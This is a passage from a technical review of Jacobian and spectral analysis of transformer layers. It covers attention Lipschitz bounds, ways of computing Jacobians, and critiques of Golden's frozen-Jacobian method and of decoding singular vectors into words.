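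The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Over a ball of inputs, it equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in that ball. A ReLU MLP has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs because ReLU's slope never exceeds 1, so the spectral norm of the MLP's Jacobian is at most the product of the spectral norms of W_out and W_in.

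Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues credit the 2021 proof to Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, and give an example in which the Jacobian's norm grows with the square of the inputs' size. A three-token version shows why. Suppose all the weight matrices are the number 1 and the tokens are R, −R and 0. The third token's query is 0, so its scores are all 0 and its attention weights are all 1/3. The query path adds the covariance of values and keys, 2R²/3, to the derivative of the third token's output with respect to its own input, and the value path adds 1/3. The total is 1 for R = 1, about 67 for R = 10 and about 6,667 for R = 100.

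Such a large derivative holds only over a short distance. With R = 100, moving the third token from 0 to 0.05 puts over 99 per cent of the weight on the first token and raises the output to about 99. The linear estimate is 333, which is impossible because the output is an average of numbers no greater than 100.

Kim and colleagues also proposed an attention function based on the distance between query and key rather than their dot product, which does have a Lipschitz constant for texts of any fixed length. The alternative is to keep standard attention and limit its inputs. Normalisation does this in practice, since the length of every vector entering the head then depends only on the learned gains. Castin and colleagues treat RMSNorm as a projection onto the unit sphere followed by attention with rescaled matrices, and conclude that a bound for inputs of length 1 covers both steps. That holds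 only for incoming vectors of length at least 1. The projection can enlarge changes to shorter vectors, through the factor 1/r in J_norm, so the combined Jacobian can exceed the bound.

### Local bounds

For one head with causal masking, with W_O left out and with N tokens no longer than R, Castin and colleagues prove that the norm of the complete Jacobian, over the whole grid of tokens, is at most

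√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(N + 1) + N)

The lone N under the root comes from the value path. If all N output tokens put their full weight on one source token, a change to that token moves every output by the same vector, and N equal vectors stacked are √N times as long as one. The term with R⁴ comes from the key and query paths, because the covariance of vectors of length at most R is at most R². Growth can be slower on ordinary text, and Castin and colleagues measured growth nearer the fourth root of N in BERT layers. The √N does not apply to a single cell of the grid, which has one source and one output token.

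Castin and colleagues also have a bound that does not depend on N, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖R²). In trained BERT and GPT-2 models, they found that a lower bound on ‖A‖R² was in the hundreds, so the exponential factor makes the bound too large to be useful at any realistic text length.

Their third result explains why examples like the one with R, −R and 0 are rare. When they scale up a fixed set of tokens, the attention weights become one-hot exponentially fast for almost every set. This is faster than R² grows, so the contributions of the key and query paths vanish and the norm settles at or below ‖W_V‖√N. Quadratic growth requires an exact tie between scores. They consider the one-hot limit an oversimplified model of real attention, where a token usually has several sources with appreciable weight.

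None of these bounds depends on how the weights fall at a particular input. That is also true of the bound of Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, which they derived in order to make vision transformers resist adversarial images, meaning images altered slightly to cause errors. Yudin and colleagues instead keep the attention weights in the formula:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ‖Sᵢ‖)

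P is the N by N matrix of attention weights, X has the N token vectors as rows, and Sᵢ is the softmax Jacobian for output token i. The value path contributes exactly ‖P‖. The key and query paths each contribute at most ‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ‖Sᵢ‖, which gives the factor of 2.

| Bound | Depends on | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Norms of the weight matrices and the inputs | N(N + 1), times the squared size of all the inputs together |
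| Castin and colleagues, general | Norms of the weight matrices, longest token | √N |
| Castin and colleagues, for very long sequences | Norms of the weight matrices, longest token | None, but exponential in R² |
| Yudin and colleagues | Also the attention weights | Up to N, times the largest softmax norm |

Yudin and colleagues evaluated their bound on 5,000 images in ViT-L, which has 196 tokens per image, and found it the tightest across the heads and layers. It may not be the tightest in language models. In the worst case ‖X‖² is NR², and their key and query term is then smaller than that of Castin and colleagues only if the largest softmax norm is below about 0.87/√N, which is 0.06 for 196 tokens and less than 0.01 for 10,000. This norm is the largest over all output tokens, so a single token that splits its attention evenly between two sources raises it to 0.5. In a causal model the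 second token has only two sources, so its softmax norm is small only if its attention is nearly one-hot.

They also offer a bound that does not depend on the attention weights, ‖W_V‖√N(1 + 2R²‖A‖), as an improvement on that of Castin and colleagues. They compare it with the earlier bound for unmasked attention, which has 4N + 1 in the theorem but N + 1 in the proof. With N + 1, the bound of Castin and colleagues is lower for long sequences when R²‖A‖ exceeds about 0.45.

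A training experiment gives better evidence that the attention weights matter. Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with a penalty on the softmax norm. Accuracy under one common attack rose from 13.1 to 18.9 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1 to 88.8 per cent. With Hu and colleagues' method, which penalises the norms of the weight matrices, accuracy under the same attack was 12.6 per cent. The softmax penalty also clearly lowered the norm of the whole model's Jacobian, whereas the weight penalty left the average norm about the same.

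For several heads, these analyses bound the norm of the combined Jacobian by the sum of the individual heads' norms. The heads reach this sum only if they all stretch the same input direction into the same output direction, so the bound can be far too high.

### Attention weights as a stand-in for the Jacobian

Using attention weights in place of a Jacobian saves computation, because every forward pass already produces them. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, examine a refined version of this shortcut. For each head and source token, they multiply the attention weight by the length of W_O vⱼ, the vector the head would write from that token if its attention weight were 1, and average over the output tokens. The sum over heads is the token's marginal attention. They compare it with the token's marginal influence,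 which they compute by taking the Jacobian from that token to each output token and adding up the Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). They scale both quantities to sum to 1 over the text.

The value path links the two. With the attention weights held constant, a head's Jacobian is aᵢⱼ W_O W_V, and multiplying it by xⱼ gives a vector of length aᵢⱼ‖W_O vⱼ‖, the quantity that marginal attention averages. This leaves out the key and query paths, which can be as large as the value path. In the head of width one, token 2 has a weight of 0.10, but its key path subtracts 0.09 and its query path adds 0.20.

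xⱼ is also an awkward test direction for marginal attention. Under Pre-Norm, the normalisation removes any change along xⱼ before it reaches the head, so the sublayer does not respond to it at all. Maiorca and colleagues assume that W_O W_V stretches xⱼ about as much as it stretches a typical direction. This assumption has some indirect support, since marginal attention tracks the Jacobian better with the factor ‖W_O vⱼ‖ than without it.

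The shortcut also adds up the norms of the heads, while the Jacobian adds up their matrices, which could cancel. If the matrices are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero, their squared norms add up and nothing cancels. Maiorca and colleagues found that the norm of the summed value-path matrices was 97 per cent of the orthogonal prediction in Pythia-410M, 96 per cent in OPT-1.3B, 92 per cent in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 83 per cent in TinyLlama-1.1B. The heads are therefore nearly orthogonal, with some cancellation. Even for orthogonal heads, the norm of the sum is well below the sum of the norms (about 0.4 of it in Qwen2.5-0.5B), but the two quantities rank the source tokens almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98.

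Adding the key and query paths left these ratios the same or slightly higher, but that does not mean the paths are small. In OPT-1.3B, the key path changed which heads dominate. For orthogonal heads, the predicted ratio of the norm of the sum to the sum of the norms rose from 0.30 to 0.46. About 11 equal heads would give the first value and about 5 the second, so a few heads seem to have very strong key paths. The predicted ratio hardly changed in Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B.

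Maiorca and colleagues tested this directly by computing both quantities in Qwen2.5-0.5B on 85 documents, correcting for position in the text. The average rank correlation was 0.635, or 0.534 without the factor ‖W_O vⱼ‖, and it was close to zero when the two quantities came from different documents. The test used the Jacobian of the whole network, from the token embeddings to the scores for the next token. That Jacobian includes the effects of every MLP and of chains of heads in successive layers, so the correlation does not show how well the weights approximate the Jacobian of a single attention sublayer.

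The value path may not be the main reason for the correlation. Maiorca and colleagues also computed the marginal influence in four Mamba models, a type of language model without attention. It correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average marginal attention of 67 other models, close to the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B's marginal influence. Some tokens are probably important to any model that predicts the text well, and both attention weights and Jacobians would then be larger for those tokens, whether or not one approximates the other.

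## How is a block's Jacobian computed, and which choices change the result?

We can compute a block's Jacobian by recording the activations during an ordinary run of the model and substituting them into the formulas for the MLP and attention. Most studies instead use automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation the model performs. Both methods produce the whole matrix, but if we need only its largest singular values, we can find them without forming it.

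### Building the whole matrix

Automatic differentiation can compute J in reverse or forward mode. Reverse mode takes a vector u in the output space and works back through the block to compute uᵀJ. If u is 1 in entry k and 0 elsewhere, the result is row k of J. Forward mode takes a change v to the input and computes Jv, which is column k of J if v is 1 in entry k and 0 elsewhere. J is d × d, so either mode needs d passes through the block to compute all of it, or 4,096 passes for Llama 3.1 8B. Graphics processors can run many of these passes in parallel. Fernando and Guitchounts compute the Jacobian of each of Llama's 32 blocks on 1,000 texts, about 131 million rows in total.

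The closed formulas take less arithmetic than reverse mode. For a gated MLP, we scale the rows of W_up and W_gate, add the two matrices and multiply the sum by W_down, so there is only one large matrix product. Reverse mode multiplies by all three weight matrices for every row of the Jacobian, so it does about three times as much work. For attention, we can compute W_O W_V once per head and reuse it for every text. We only have to recompute the attention weights and the key and query parts.

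In *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, Vo and Tong limit their texts to 100 tokens because differentiation takes a lot of computation. They suggest deriving the attention Jacobian from the attention weights, which the model has already computed. The weights are enough for the value path, but the key and query paths also require the queries, keys and values. These formulas are easy to program incorrectly. A quick test is to multiply the finished matrix by a few random vectors and compare the results with the same products computed by forward-mode differentiation.

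### Memory

In float32, the format that uses four bytes per number, one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 67 MB. Larger collections grow quickly:

| Matrices, with d = 4,096 | Size in float32 |
|---|---|
| One same-token Jacobian | 67 MB |
| One for each of 32 blocks | 2.1 GB |
| From each of 100 tokens to the last token | 6.7 GB |
| The full grid for 100 tokens | 671 GB |
| One for each of 32 blocks and 1,000 texts | 2.1 TB |

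Storing only the cells that causal masking leaves non-zero still takes 339 GB. Jaca and colleagues use contexts of up to 3,096 tokens in a model with d = 1,536, where the full grid would take about 90 TB.

The number of backward passes depends only on the number of outputs. The 4,096 passes from the last token therefore give its Jacobians with respect to all 100 source tokens, whereas the Jacobians for every pair of source and target tokens take 409,600 passes.

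Researchers save memory in different ways. Fernando and Guitchounts keep a running mean of the Jacobians, along with statistics for each text. Jaca and colleagues differentiate the MLP one group of tokens at a time. Aubry and colleagues use fewer prompts and quantise some of their models, rounding the weights to a coarser format. Quantisation changes a model slightly, so the Jacobians they compute for those models are not exactly those of the originals.

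### Finding the largest singular values without the matrix

Power iteration finds the spectral norm from products of J and Jᵀ with vectors:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Jv with forward mode. The length of u is the current estimate of σ₁.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu with reverse mode.
4. Replace v with w/‖w‖ and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which scales its component along the k-th right singular vector by σₖ², so the component along the leading vector outgrows the others. For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), starting from v = (1, 0), the first three estimates are 2.236, 2.287 and 2.288, and the true value is 2.288. The estimate never exceeds the true value.

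Jaca and colleagues apply this method to attention over a whole text, so their v has an entry for every dimension of every token. They run 50 rounds, which take 100 passes through the sublayer.

The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the top two singular values. If σ₂ is 90 per cent of σ₁, 50 rounds shrink the second component relative to the first by a factor of about 38,000. If it is 99 per cent, the factor is only 2.7. The estimate of σ₁ may still be close, because the two values are almost the same, but v is then a mixture of two singular vectors. Studies of singular vectors therefore need a stricter convergence test than studies of the norm.

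Random vectors also give J's average response, measured as the mean of ‖Jv‖² over random unit vectors v. This mean equals the sum of J's squared singular values divided by d. Jaca and colleagues report it for the MLP as its isotropic expansion. Because lengths are squared, a value of 4 corresponds to a typical doubling in length. Multiplying the mean by d and dividing by σ₁² gives the stable rank, again without forming the full matrix.

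Randomised methods find the k leading singular values and vectors together. We multiply J by slightly more than k random vectors, say k + 10, and convert the results into perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Q. Reverse mode then gives QᵀJ, which has k + 10 rows. Its singular values and right singular vectors approximate the leading ones of J, and multiplying its left singular vectors by Q approximates J's leading left singular vectors. For k = 64, this takes 74 forward and 74 reverse passes instead of 4,096. These methods work best when the singular values fall quickly after the k-th. The skip connection can leave a long run of values near 1, in which case we need a few extra multiplications by J and Jᵀ.

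Lanczos methods use the same products as power iteration but keep the vectors from every round and find the combination of them that J stretches most. From the same starting vector, they estimate σ₁ at least as well and also estimate the next few singular values. Rounding errors gradually make the stored vectors less perpendicular, so the program has to correct them as it goes.

These methods are poorly suited to finding the smallest singular values, so Fernando and Guitchounts fully decompose each Jacobian to obtain its condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. When they multiply the Jacobians of successive blocks, however, they keep only 512 singular values, which limits any effective rank to 512. Their Llama spectra come from this truncated calculation, including the spectrum of the last block alone, which has an effective rank of about 436. An effective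 rank that close to 512 means the retained values are nearly equal, so the discarded ones are unlikely to be negligible and 436 is probably too low.

### Numerical precision

A derivative estimated in float16 by changing the input slightly and measuring the output can reflect mostly rounding error. Float16 is a two-byte format, and its consecutive numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. When Jaca and colleagues perturbed a model's activations by ever smaller amounts, the change they measured in later layers stopped shrinking at about this size.

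Automatic differentiation avoids that subtraction, but it still rounds every operation. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) computes frozen Jacobians, which hold the attention weights, normalisation scales and gates constant. Multiplying the frozen Jacobian by the model's input should reproduce the output exactly, but rounding left a relative error of about one part in a million in float32 and one in a thousand in float16.

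Fernando and Guitchounts convert each block to float32 and add up the Jacobians in float64. But some of their condition numbers are around a million, and float32 is precise to about one part in ten million, so the smallest singular values in those blocks are only about ten times the rounding error on the largest. Recomputing a few of these Jacobians in float64 would show whether rounding affects the result.

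### Why published figures are hard to compare

The five studies differentiate different functions, though all of them describe the result as a Jacobian of a transformer's layers or components.

| Study | Part of the model | Skip connection | Tokens | Context | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubry and colleagues | Whole block | Removed | Each pair of tokens separately | Real prompts | Inside |
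| Fernando and Guitchounts | Whole block | Included, with a second analysis without it | Last token only | None | Inside |
| Vo and Tong | Each sublayer | Removed | Last token only | Real text, up to 100 tokens | Inside |
| Jaca and colleagues | Each sublayer | Treated separately | MLP: each token; attention: full grid | Real text | Outside |
| Golden | From the embeddings to each layer's output; also single layers and sublayers | Included for layers, removed for sublayers | All input tokens to the last output token | Real prompts | Inside, but frozen |

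Each choice can change the spectral norm considerably. Adding the skip connection to the two-by-two matrix above raises its norm from 2.29 to 3.26. If the derivative leaves out normalisation, the result lacks the factor 1/r. For example, with r = 10 and no learned gains, an MLP whose own Jacobian has a norm of 20 gives an update Jacobian with a norm of at most 2 when normalisation is included.

The full grid for attention has a norm at least as large as that of any one cell. If all 100 tokens in a text attend to the same source, then on the value path the grid's norm is ten times that of a single cell. The norms of the sublayers also don't determine the norm of the block. The norm of (I + R_mlp)(I + R_attn) is at most the product of the two factors' norms, and it equals that product only if the direction that attention produces most strongly is also the one the MLP stretches most.

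Golden's main results span several layers, so a value reported for layer 20 covers everything from the embeddings to that layer's output. Averaging Jacobians across texts also affects the result. Fernando and Guitchounts compute condition numbers for each text but eigenvalues from the mean Jacobian.

Vo and Tong call the largest singular value the spectral radius, a name that normally refers to the largest absolute eigenvalue. For the two-by-two matrix, the largest singular value is 2.29 and the largest absolute eigenvalue is 2. Aubry and colleagues write the input token's index before the output token's, the reverse of the J(i,j) notation used here.

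### The single-token shortcut

Fernando and Guitchounts run each text through the model and save the last token's activation at each block. They then pass that activation alone through a copy of the block and differentiate the output with respect to it. They call these Jacobians exact, which is true only for a one-token input. The activation still reflects context from earlier blocks, but the copied block can't attend to any other tokens.

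With only one source token, the attention weight is 1 whatever the score. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that the token's position doesn't matter because its query and key rotate by the same angle. That is true, but the score has no effect on the result in any case. The key and query paths vanish, as they do for the first token of any text. For a Pre-Norm model such as Llama, the attention factor becomes

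I + (Σ W_O W_V) J_norm

where the sum is over heads. In context, each head's W_O W_V would have the weight the token gives itself, and the key and query paths would add to it.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example of a head with width one, token 2's three paths add up to 0.21. When token 2 is alone, the value path contributes 1, nearly five times as much.

Real heads also spread their attention over multiple tokens. Jaca and colleagues found that attention entropy in their 1.5-billion-parameter model was between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum. With 100 source tokens, this is the entropy of attention spread evenly over roughly 6 to 40 of them. The weight of 1 therefore probably overstates the value path of most heads, and it gives the most influence to the heads that would otherwise attend elsewhere.

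The MLP factor changes too, because it depends on y. In the isolated block, attention adds the token's own value instead of a mixture of values from the text, so the gates and the normalisation scale are computed from a vector that the model didn't produce at that position in the text.

The shortcut also removes most of the variation in the attention factor, because W_O and W_V are fixed and only J_norm differs between texts. Without the query path, Llama's shared value matrices limit the attention update to rank 1,024. OLMo 3 7B, which Fernando and Guitchounts also study, has no such limit because each of its 32 heads has its own value matrix. The shortcut could therefore cause part of any difference between the two models.

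They list three ways their work differs from that of Aubry and colleagues: they include the skip connection, compute eigenvalues, and compare a model before and after training. The missing context is a fourth difference, and it makes it hard to attribute a disagreement between the two studies to any of the other three.

Fernando and Guitchounts could check, without computing a Jacobian, whether they evaluated the MLP at the right vector. They already save the last token's activation before attention and before the MLP, so they could pass the first through the isolated attention sublayer, add the skip connection and compare the result with the second. A large gap would mean that the vector was wrong.

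To compare the Jacobians themselves, we would save the vectors of all tokens entering the block, hold all but the last token's vector constant, and differentiate the last output with respect to the last input. The other tokens' keys and values don't change, so we can compute them once, but the calculation still needs 4,096 rows per text. A few dozen texts would be enough for a first comparison of the two versions' singular values, leading singular vectors and self-alignment at each layer. We should compare the update Jacobians, because the identity term can hide differences between the full Jacobians. We could then separate the two sources of error by combining the shortcut's attention factor with the MLP factor at the true y.

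The same backward passes can give the cross-token Jacobians if we let the other inputs vary. Comparing their sizes with that of the same-token Jacobian would show how sensitive the last token's output is to the rest of the text, relative to its own input.

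## What changes when the nonlinear parts are frozen before differentiating?

Under Pre-Norm, a sublayer's update Jacobian sends the current activation to zero, so it can't be used to explain how the sublayer produced its output. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, builds a different matrix for that purpose. Golden runs the model on a text, fixes every normalisation scale, MLP gate and attention weight at its value from that run, and then differentiates. The result is the frozen Jacobian, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian after PyTorch's `detach` command, which makes automatic differentiation treat a quantity as a constant.

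Freezing the nonlinear parts changes the derivative but not the model's output. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention weights to study small models without MLPs or normalisation, and Golden later extended the approach to full-size language models.

### Why the frozen matrix reproduces the output

Every operation in these models has the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. If we hold A(x) constant and differentiate, the Jacobian is A(x), and multiplying it by x gives the output. The ordinary derivative has extra terms because A(x) also changes with x.

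| Component | Output | Frozen Jacobian | What the ordinary Jacobian adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x/r | I/r | −x̂x̂ᵀ/r |
| Gated MLP | W_down (s ⊙ W_up x) | W_down diag(s) W_up | W_down diag(t) W_gate |
| Attention head, output token i | Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ | aᵢⱼ W_O W_V for each source token j | The key and query paths |
| Skip connection | x | I | Nothing |

For RMSNorm, multiplying x by the frozen matrix divides it by r, as the normalisation does. The ordinary matrix instead includes a projection that removes x. The small constant that prevents division by zero causes no error in the frozen version because it is part of r.

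The gated neuron from the MLP section, with g = 2 and u = 3, adds 1.76 × 3 = 5.28 times its output vector. Multiplying its frozen matrix by x gives the same 5.28, while the ordinary matrix gives about 11.8 because it also counts the gate's response to x. In the attention head of width one, the frozen calculation gives the correct output, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Multiplying each ordinary derivative by the corresponding value, key or query and adding the products gives 1.30.

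Frozen matrices multiply like ordinary Jacobians, so multiplying a block's frozen Jacobian by the block's input gives the block's output, and the same holds for the whole model. With several tokens, the output at token i is the sum of J_f(i,j) xⱼ over the source tokens j, where xⱼ is the input at token j and J_f(i,j) is the frozen matrix from token j to token i. For the whole model, Golden computes one d by d matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next word.

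Some biases break this equality. A bias on the values, or on W_up or W_down, adds a constant that is not multiplied by x, so Golden restricts the method to models whose linear layers have no biases. Biases on the queries, keys and gates would not break it, because they affect the output only through quantities that the method freezes.

Golden tested models up to Qwen 3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that the Jacobian with the nonlinear parts frozen reproduces the output to about one part in a million in float32 and less than one part in ten trillion in float64. The remaining error is due to rounding, since an approximation error would not have shrunk with the extra digits. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output of the same models.

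### Decomposing an output and predicting a change

The frozen Jacobian splits an existing output into contributions from tokens and input directions. The ordinary Jacobian predicts how the output will respond to a small change. The two-input ReLU example shows how differently they behave. At x = (1, −0.5), with RMSNorm in front of the MLP, the MLP's output is (2.53, 0.63). The frozen Jacobian has rows (2.53, 0) and (1.26, 1.26), and multiplying it by x gives (2.53, 0.63). The ordinary update Jacobian gives (0, 0). Now raise the second entry of x slightly:

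| Change to x | True change in the MLP's output | Ordinary prediction | Frozen prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | (0.096, 0.155) | (0.101, 0.152) | (0, 0.126) |
| (0, 0.01) | (0.0101, 0.0152) | (0.0101, 0.0152) | (0, 0.0126) |

Moving the second entry toward zero makes x shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and the first output rises. The frozen matrix omits this effect. Its error relative to the change is as large for the small step as for the big one, whereas the ordinary Jacobian's prediction improves as the step shrinks.

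By the product rule, when x changes by a small step e, the output A(x)x changes by about Ae + (δA)x, where δA is the resulting change in A. Freezing A before differentiating keeps only the first term. Both terms shrink in proportion to e, so the second doesn't become negligible relative to the first for small steps.

In the attention head of width one, token 2 has the value 0, so in the frozen decomposition it contributes nothing and token 1 supplies the entire output of 0.9. But the output depends on token 2's query. If that query were 0 instead of 1, both attention weights and the output would be 0.5. A frozen decomposition shows what the head copied, given its attention weights. To find out which tokens determined those weights, we would need the key and query paths or an actual change to the input.

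### Why "locally linear" can mislead

The first version of Golden's paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. "Locally linear" normally means that one matrix describes the function throughout some neighbourhood of the input. This holds within each region of a ReLU MLP without biases or normalisation, but a transformer with normalisation, smooth gates and softmax attention has no such regions.

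The published version describes the map as "pointwise linear", and Golden writes that it holds only at the input where the program computed it, because the frozen Jacobian would be extremely different a short distance away. The map's failure at other inputs doesn't require so large a change. The scales, gates and attention weights vary continuously, so a small enough step barely alters the frozen matrix. The original matrix still predicts nearby outputs poorly because even a slight change in the matrix is multiplied by the whole of x.

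Golden sees little need to study nearby inputs, since a language model's inputs are always embeddings of real tokens. This is reasonable for the first layer, but activations deeper in the network vary much more finely, and a researcher who edits one wants to know what the edit will do. Even at the first layer, replacing a word changes the gates and attention weights, so the frozen matrix for the old text doesn't give the output for the new text.

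*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note from Columbia University, points out that although the residual stream is a sum, adding a vector at one layer changes the input of every later sublayer, and each responds nonlinearly. The note doesn't discuss Golden's method, but the argument applies to it because the later layers' frozen matrices were computed from the unedited activations.

### Other matrices also reproduce the output

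Exact reconstruction is a weak test because many matrices pass it. For a single token with input x and output y, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, however the model computes y from x.

Golden's matrix follows the model's structure much more closely than that, but the structure still leaves a choice of what to freeze. A gated neuron adds g × sigmoid(g) × u times its output vector. For Llama's gate, Golden freezes g × sigmoid(g) and differentiates u, so the neuron's input direction is its up vector. We could equally freeze u × sigmoid(g) and differentiate g, which makes the input direction the gate vector. Both choices give the same multiplier on the output vector (with g = 2 and u = 3, 1.76 × 3 = 2.64 × 2 = 5.28), but the two frozen Jacobians can have different singular values and right singular vectors.

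The ordinary Jacobian involves no such choice, because only one matrix predicts small changes in every direction. The frozen Jacobian's rank and input directions, however, depend partly on what the researcher decided to freeze. Repeating the analysis with the gate path in place of the up path would show how much the choice matters in a real model.

### Stable rank across depth

Golden examines depth in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers and d = 3,072, using the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The model's most likely next word is "most". Golden measures dimension by stable rank and reports it for two kinds of frozen matrix.

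The first kind of matrix covers everything from the embeddings to layer k, and its stable rank falls steadily as k increases. The stable rank also falls steadily if the matrix ends at the attention or MLP output of layer k, before the skip connection joins, except for a slight rise at layer 3. The second kind covers layer k alone, and Golden reports a large peak in its stable rank near the end of the network.

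A product of many matrices tends to concentrate on a few directions even if each factor responds to many, as Everett found in deep stacks with random weights. The steady fall from the embeddings onward therefore doesn't show that each later layer responds to only a few directions. The single-layer figures are more direct evidence, and they suggest the opposite for layers near the end of the network.

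The peak in the layer-output curve also doesn't necessarily mean that the layer uses more directions, since a weaker leading direction could produce it. A whole layer's matrix includes the identity from the skip connection, and its stable rank depends heavily on the strongest direction. The earlier example, a 4,096-dimensional matrix that stretches one direction tenfold, has a stable rank of about 42. If it stretched that direction only fivefold, its stable rank would be about 165, although it would still stretch only one direction.

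For longer texts, the matrix from the embeddings to layer k is the product of each layer's full grid of token-to-token matrices. Multiplying only one token's single-layer matrices leaves out the information that travels through other tokens. Golden notes in the paper that these cross-token terms are missing, and later describes the model as a product of each layer's set of matrices in a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*.

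A larger sample exists only for the whole model. Golden reports that over 100 short phrases, the frozen Jacobian for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Later tokens had higher values in Qwen than in Llama. At a stable rank of 1.06, the leading direction accounts for 94 per cent of the total squared singular values. Even if the remaining 6 per cent were spread evenly over the other 3,071 directions, the squared version of the entropy measure would be about 2, so the matrix also has a low effective rank by that measure.

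The comparison between the models is imperfect because Llama's first token is a marker for the start of the text, while Qwen doesn't use one, so its first token is an actual word. In each model, the first token's matrix also has the largest singular values. Golden attributes this to positional information mixing with meaning, but that is a conjecture. The rotation of queries and keys can affect the frozen matrix only by changing the attention weights.

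### Decoding singular vectors into words

A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final activation with the unembedding matrix, which contains a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Golden compares each left singular vector with the same matrix and lists the tokens that score highest. Golden compares the right singular vectors with the input embeddings, using cosine similarity.

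On the bridge prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the left singular vectors of the whole model's frozen Jacobian gave possible next words such as "most" and "first". The right singular vectors gave words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and others with no clear connection to it. The two sets resemble each other in image-denoising networks, but Golden found that they differ substantially in language models. This comparison covers the whole model from the embeddings to the last layer, so it doesn't establish whether the input and output directions of a single block differ.

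Golden also decoded the matrices from the embeddings to successive layers in larger models. The table shows the first four tokens for the leading left singular vector of the first input token, at three depths.

| Model and predicted word | Earlier layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, "Golden" | 15: wil, i, Mage, gnu | 20: bridge, toll, exit, Bridge | 29: only, Richmond, final, last |
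| Gemma 3 4B, "Golden" | 14: only, that, the, nt | 22: only, bridge, one, most | 29: only, most, bridge, one |
| Qwen 3 14B, "only" | 25: largest, most, first, longest | 28: bridge, longest, largest, first | 33: only, first, last, most |

The decoded words become relevant with depth, and in Qwen the predicted word reaches the top of the list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word "Golden" leads the list at layer 29 for the word "The" but not for the start marker. In Llama 3.2 3B, Golden found that the two leading singular vectors of the first ten layers have almost no overlap with those of the final layer, with the overlap starting to grow at layer 11. The decoded words at layer 19 include "Only", although the model predicts "most".

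The second and third singular vectors fit the pattern less well. At layer 28, Llama's second vector for the start marker still gave code fragments, and Qwen's third vector for the word "out" gave "Saddam, Mosul, Kuwait". The tables highlight bridge and road words, which makes the pattern look cleaner than it does in the full lists.

A large singular value also doesn't guarantee a large contribution to the output, because the frozen matrix maps x to a sum of terms σₖ(vₖ·x)uₖ, and vₖ·x may be close to zero. Ranking the directions by the size of σₖ(vₖ·x) would better suit a method meant to explain one output. Reversing the signs of both uₖ and vₖ leaves the matrix unchanged but reverses which tokens score highest for uₖ. We can resolve this ambiguity by choosing the signs that make vₖ·x positive.

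Golden leaves out the early layers because their tokens are unintelligible, and compares the appearance of readable words in later layers to a phase change in the representation. The decoding method could also produce this pattern. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post about a different technique, explains that applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer assumes that the layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that nothing in the architecture guarantees this. An early layer could carry information about bridges in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read. Multiplying the early singular vectors by the frozen matrices of the remaining layers before decoding them would help distinguish the two explanations.

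The 100 short phrases, such as "To see" and "Will break", are the basis for several comparisons between Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. Golden counts how many phrases fit each pattern:

| Pattern in the decoded words | Phrases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both models' leading vectors give similar common next words | 21 |
| Llama's other vectors are more abstract than Qwen's | 14 |
| Qwen's other vectors include related words in other languages | 38 |
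| One of Qwen's other vectors consists mostly of word fragments | 33 |

The multilingual pattern is the easiest to check, because Chinese words are easy to recognise. For "The fast car", Qwen's second vector included the Chinese words for speed and overtaking. The contrast between abstract and direct meanings depends much more on judgement. For "Could drive", Llama's words were "distracted", "fleets" and "uninsured" and Qwen's were "drunk" and "uphill", which hardly differ in abstraction. This contrast could be chance, because 14 phrases fit it but there is no count of phrases with the opposite contrast. The 21 phrases in the first row are also weak evidence for the hypothesis that the leading direction in transformers generally sets up grammar and likely words.

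The layer-by-layer decodings rest on a single prompt, though computing more would not take long. According to Golden, the frozen Jacobians for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B take about ten seconds on one graphics card, so 10,000 prompts would take a little over a day. A Lanczos version finds the top 16 singular vectors in Gemma 3 4B for texts of up to 100 tokens. No one seems to have independently replicated the stable ranks or the decoded words as of October 2026. The reconstruction follows from the algebra, so it hardly needs replication.

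### Steering with a frozen Jacobian

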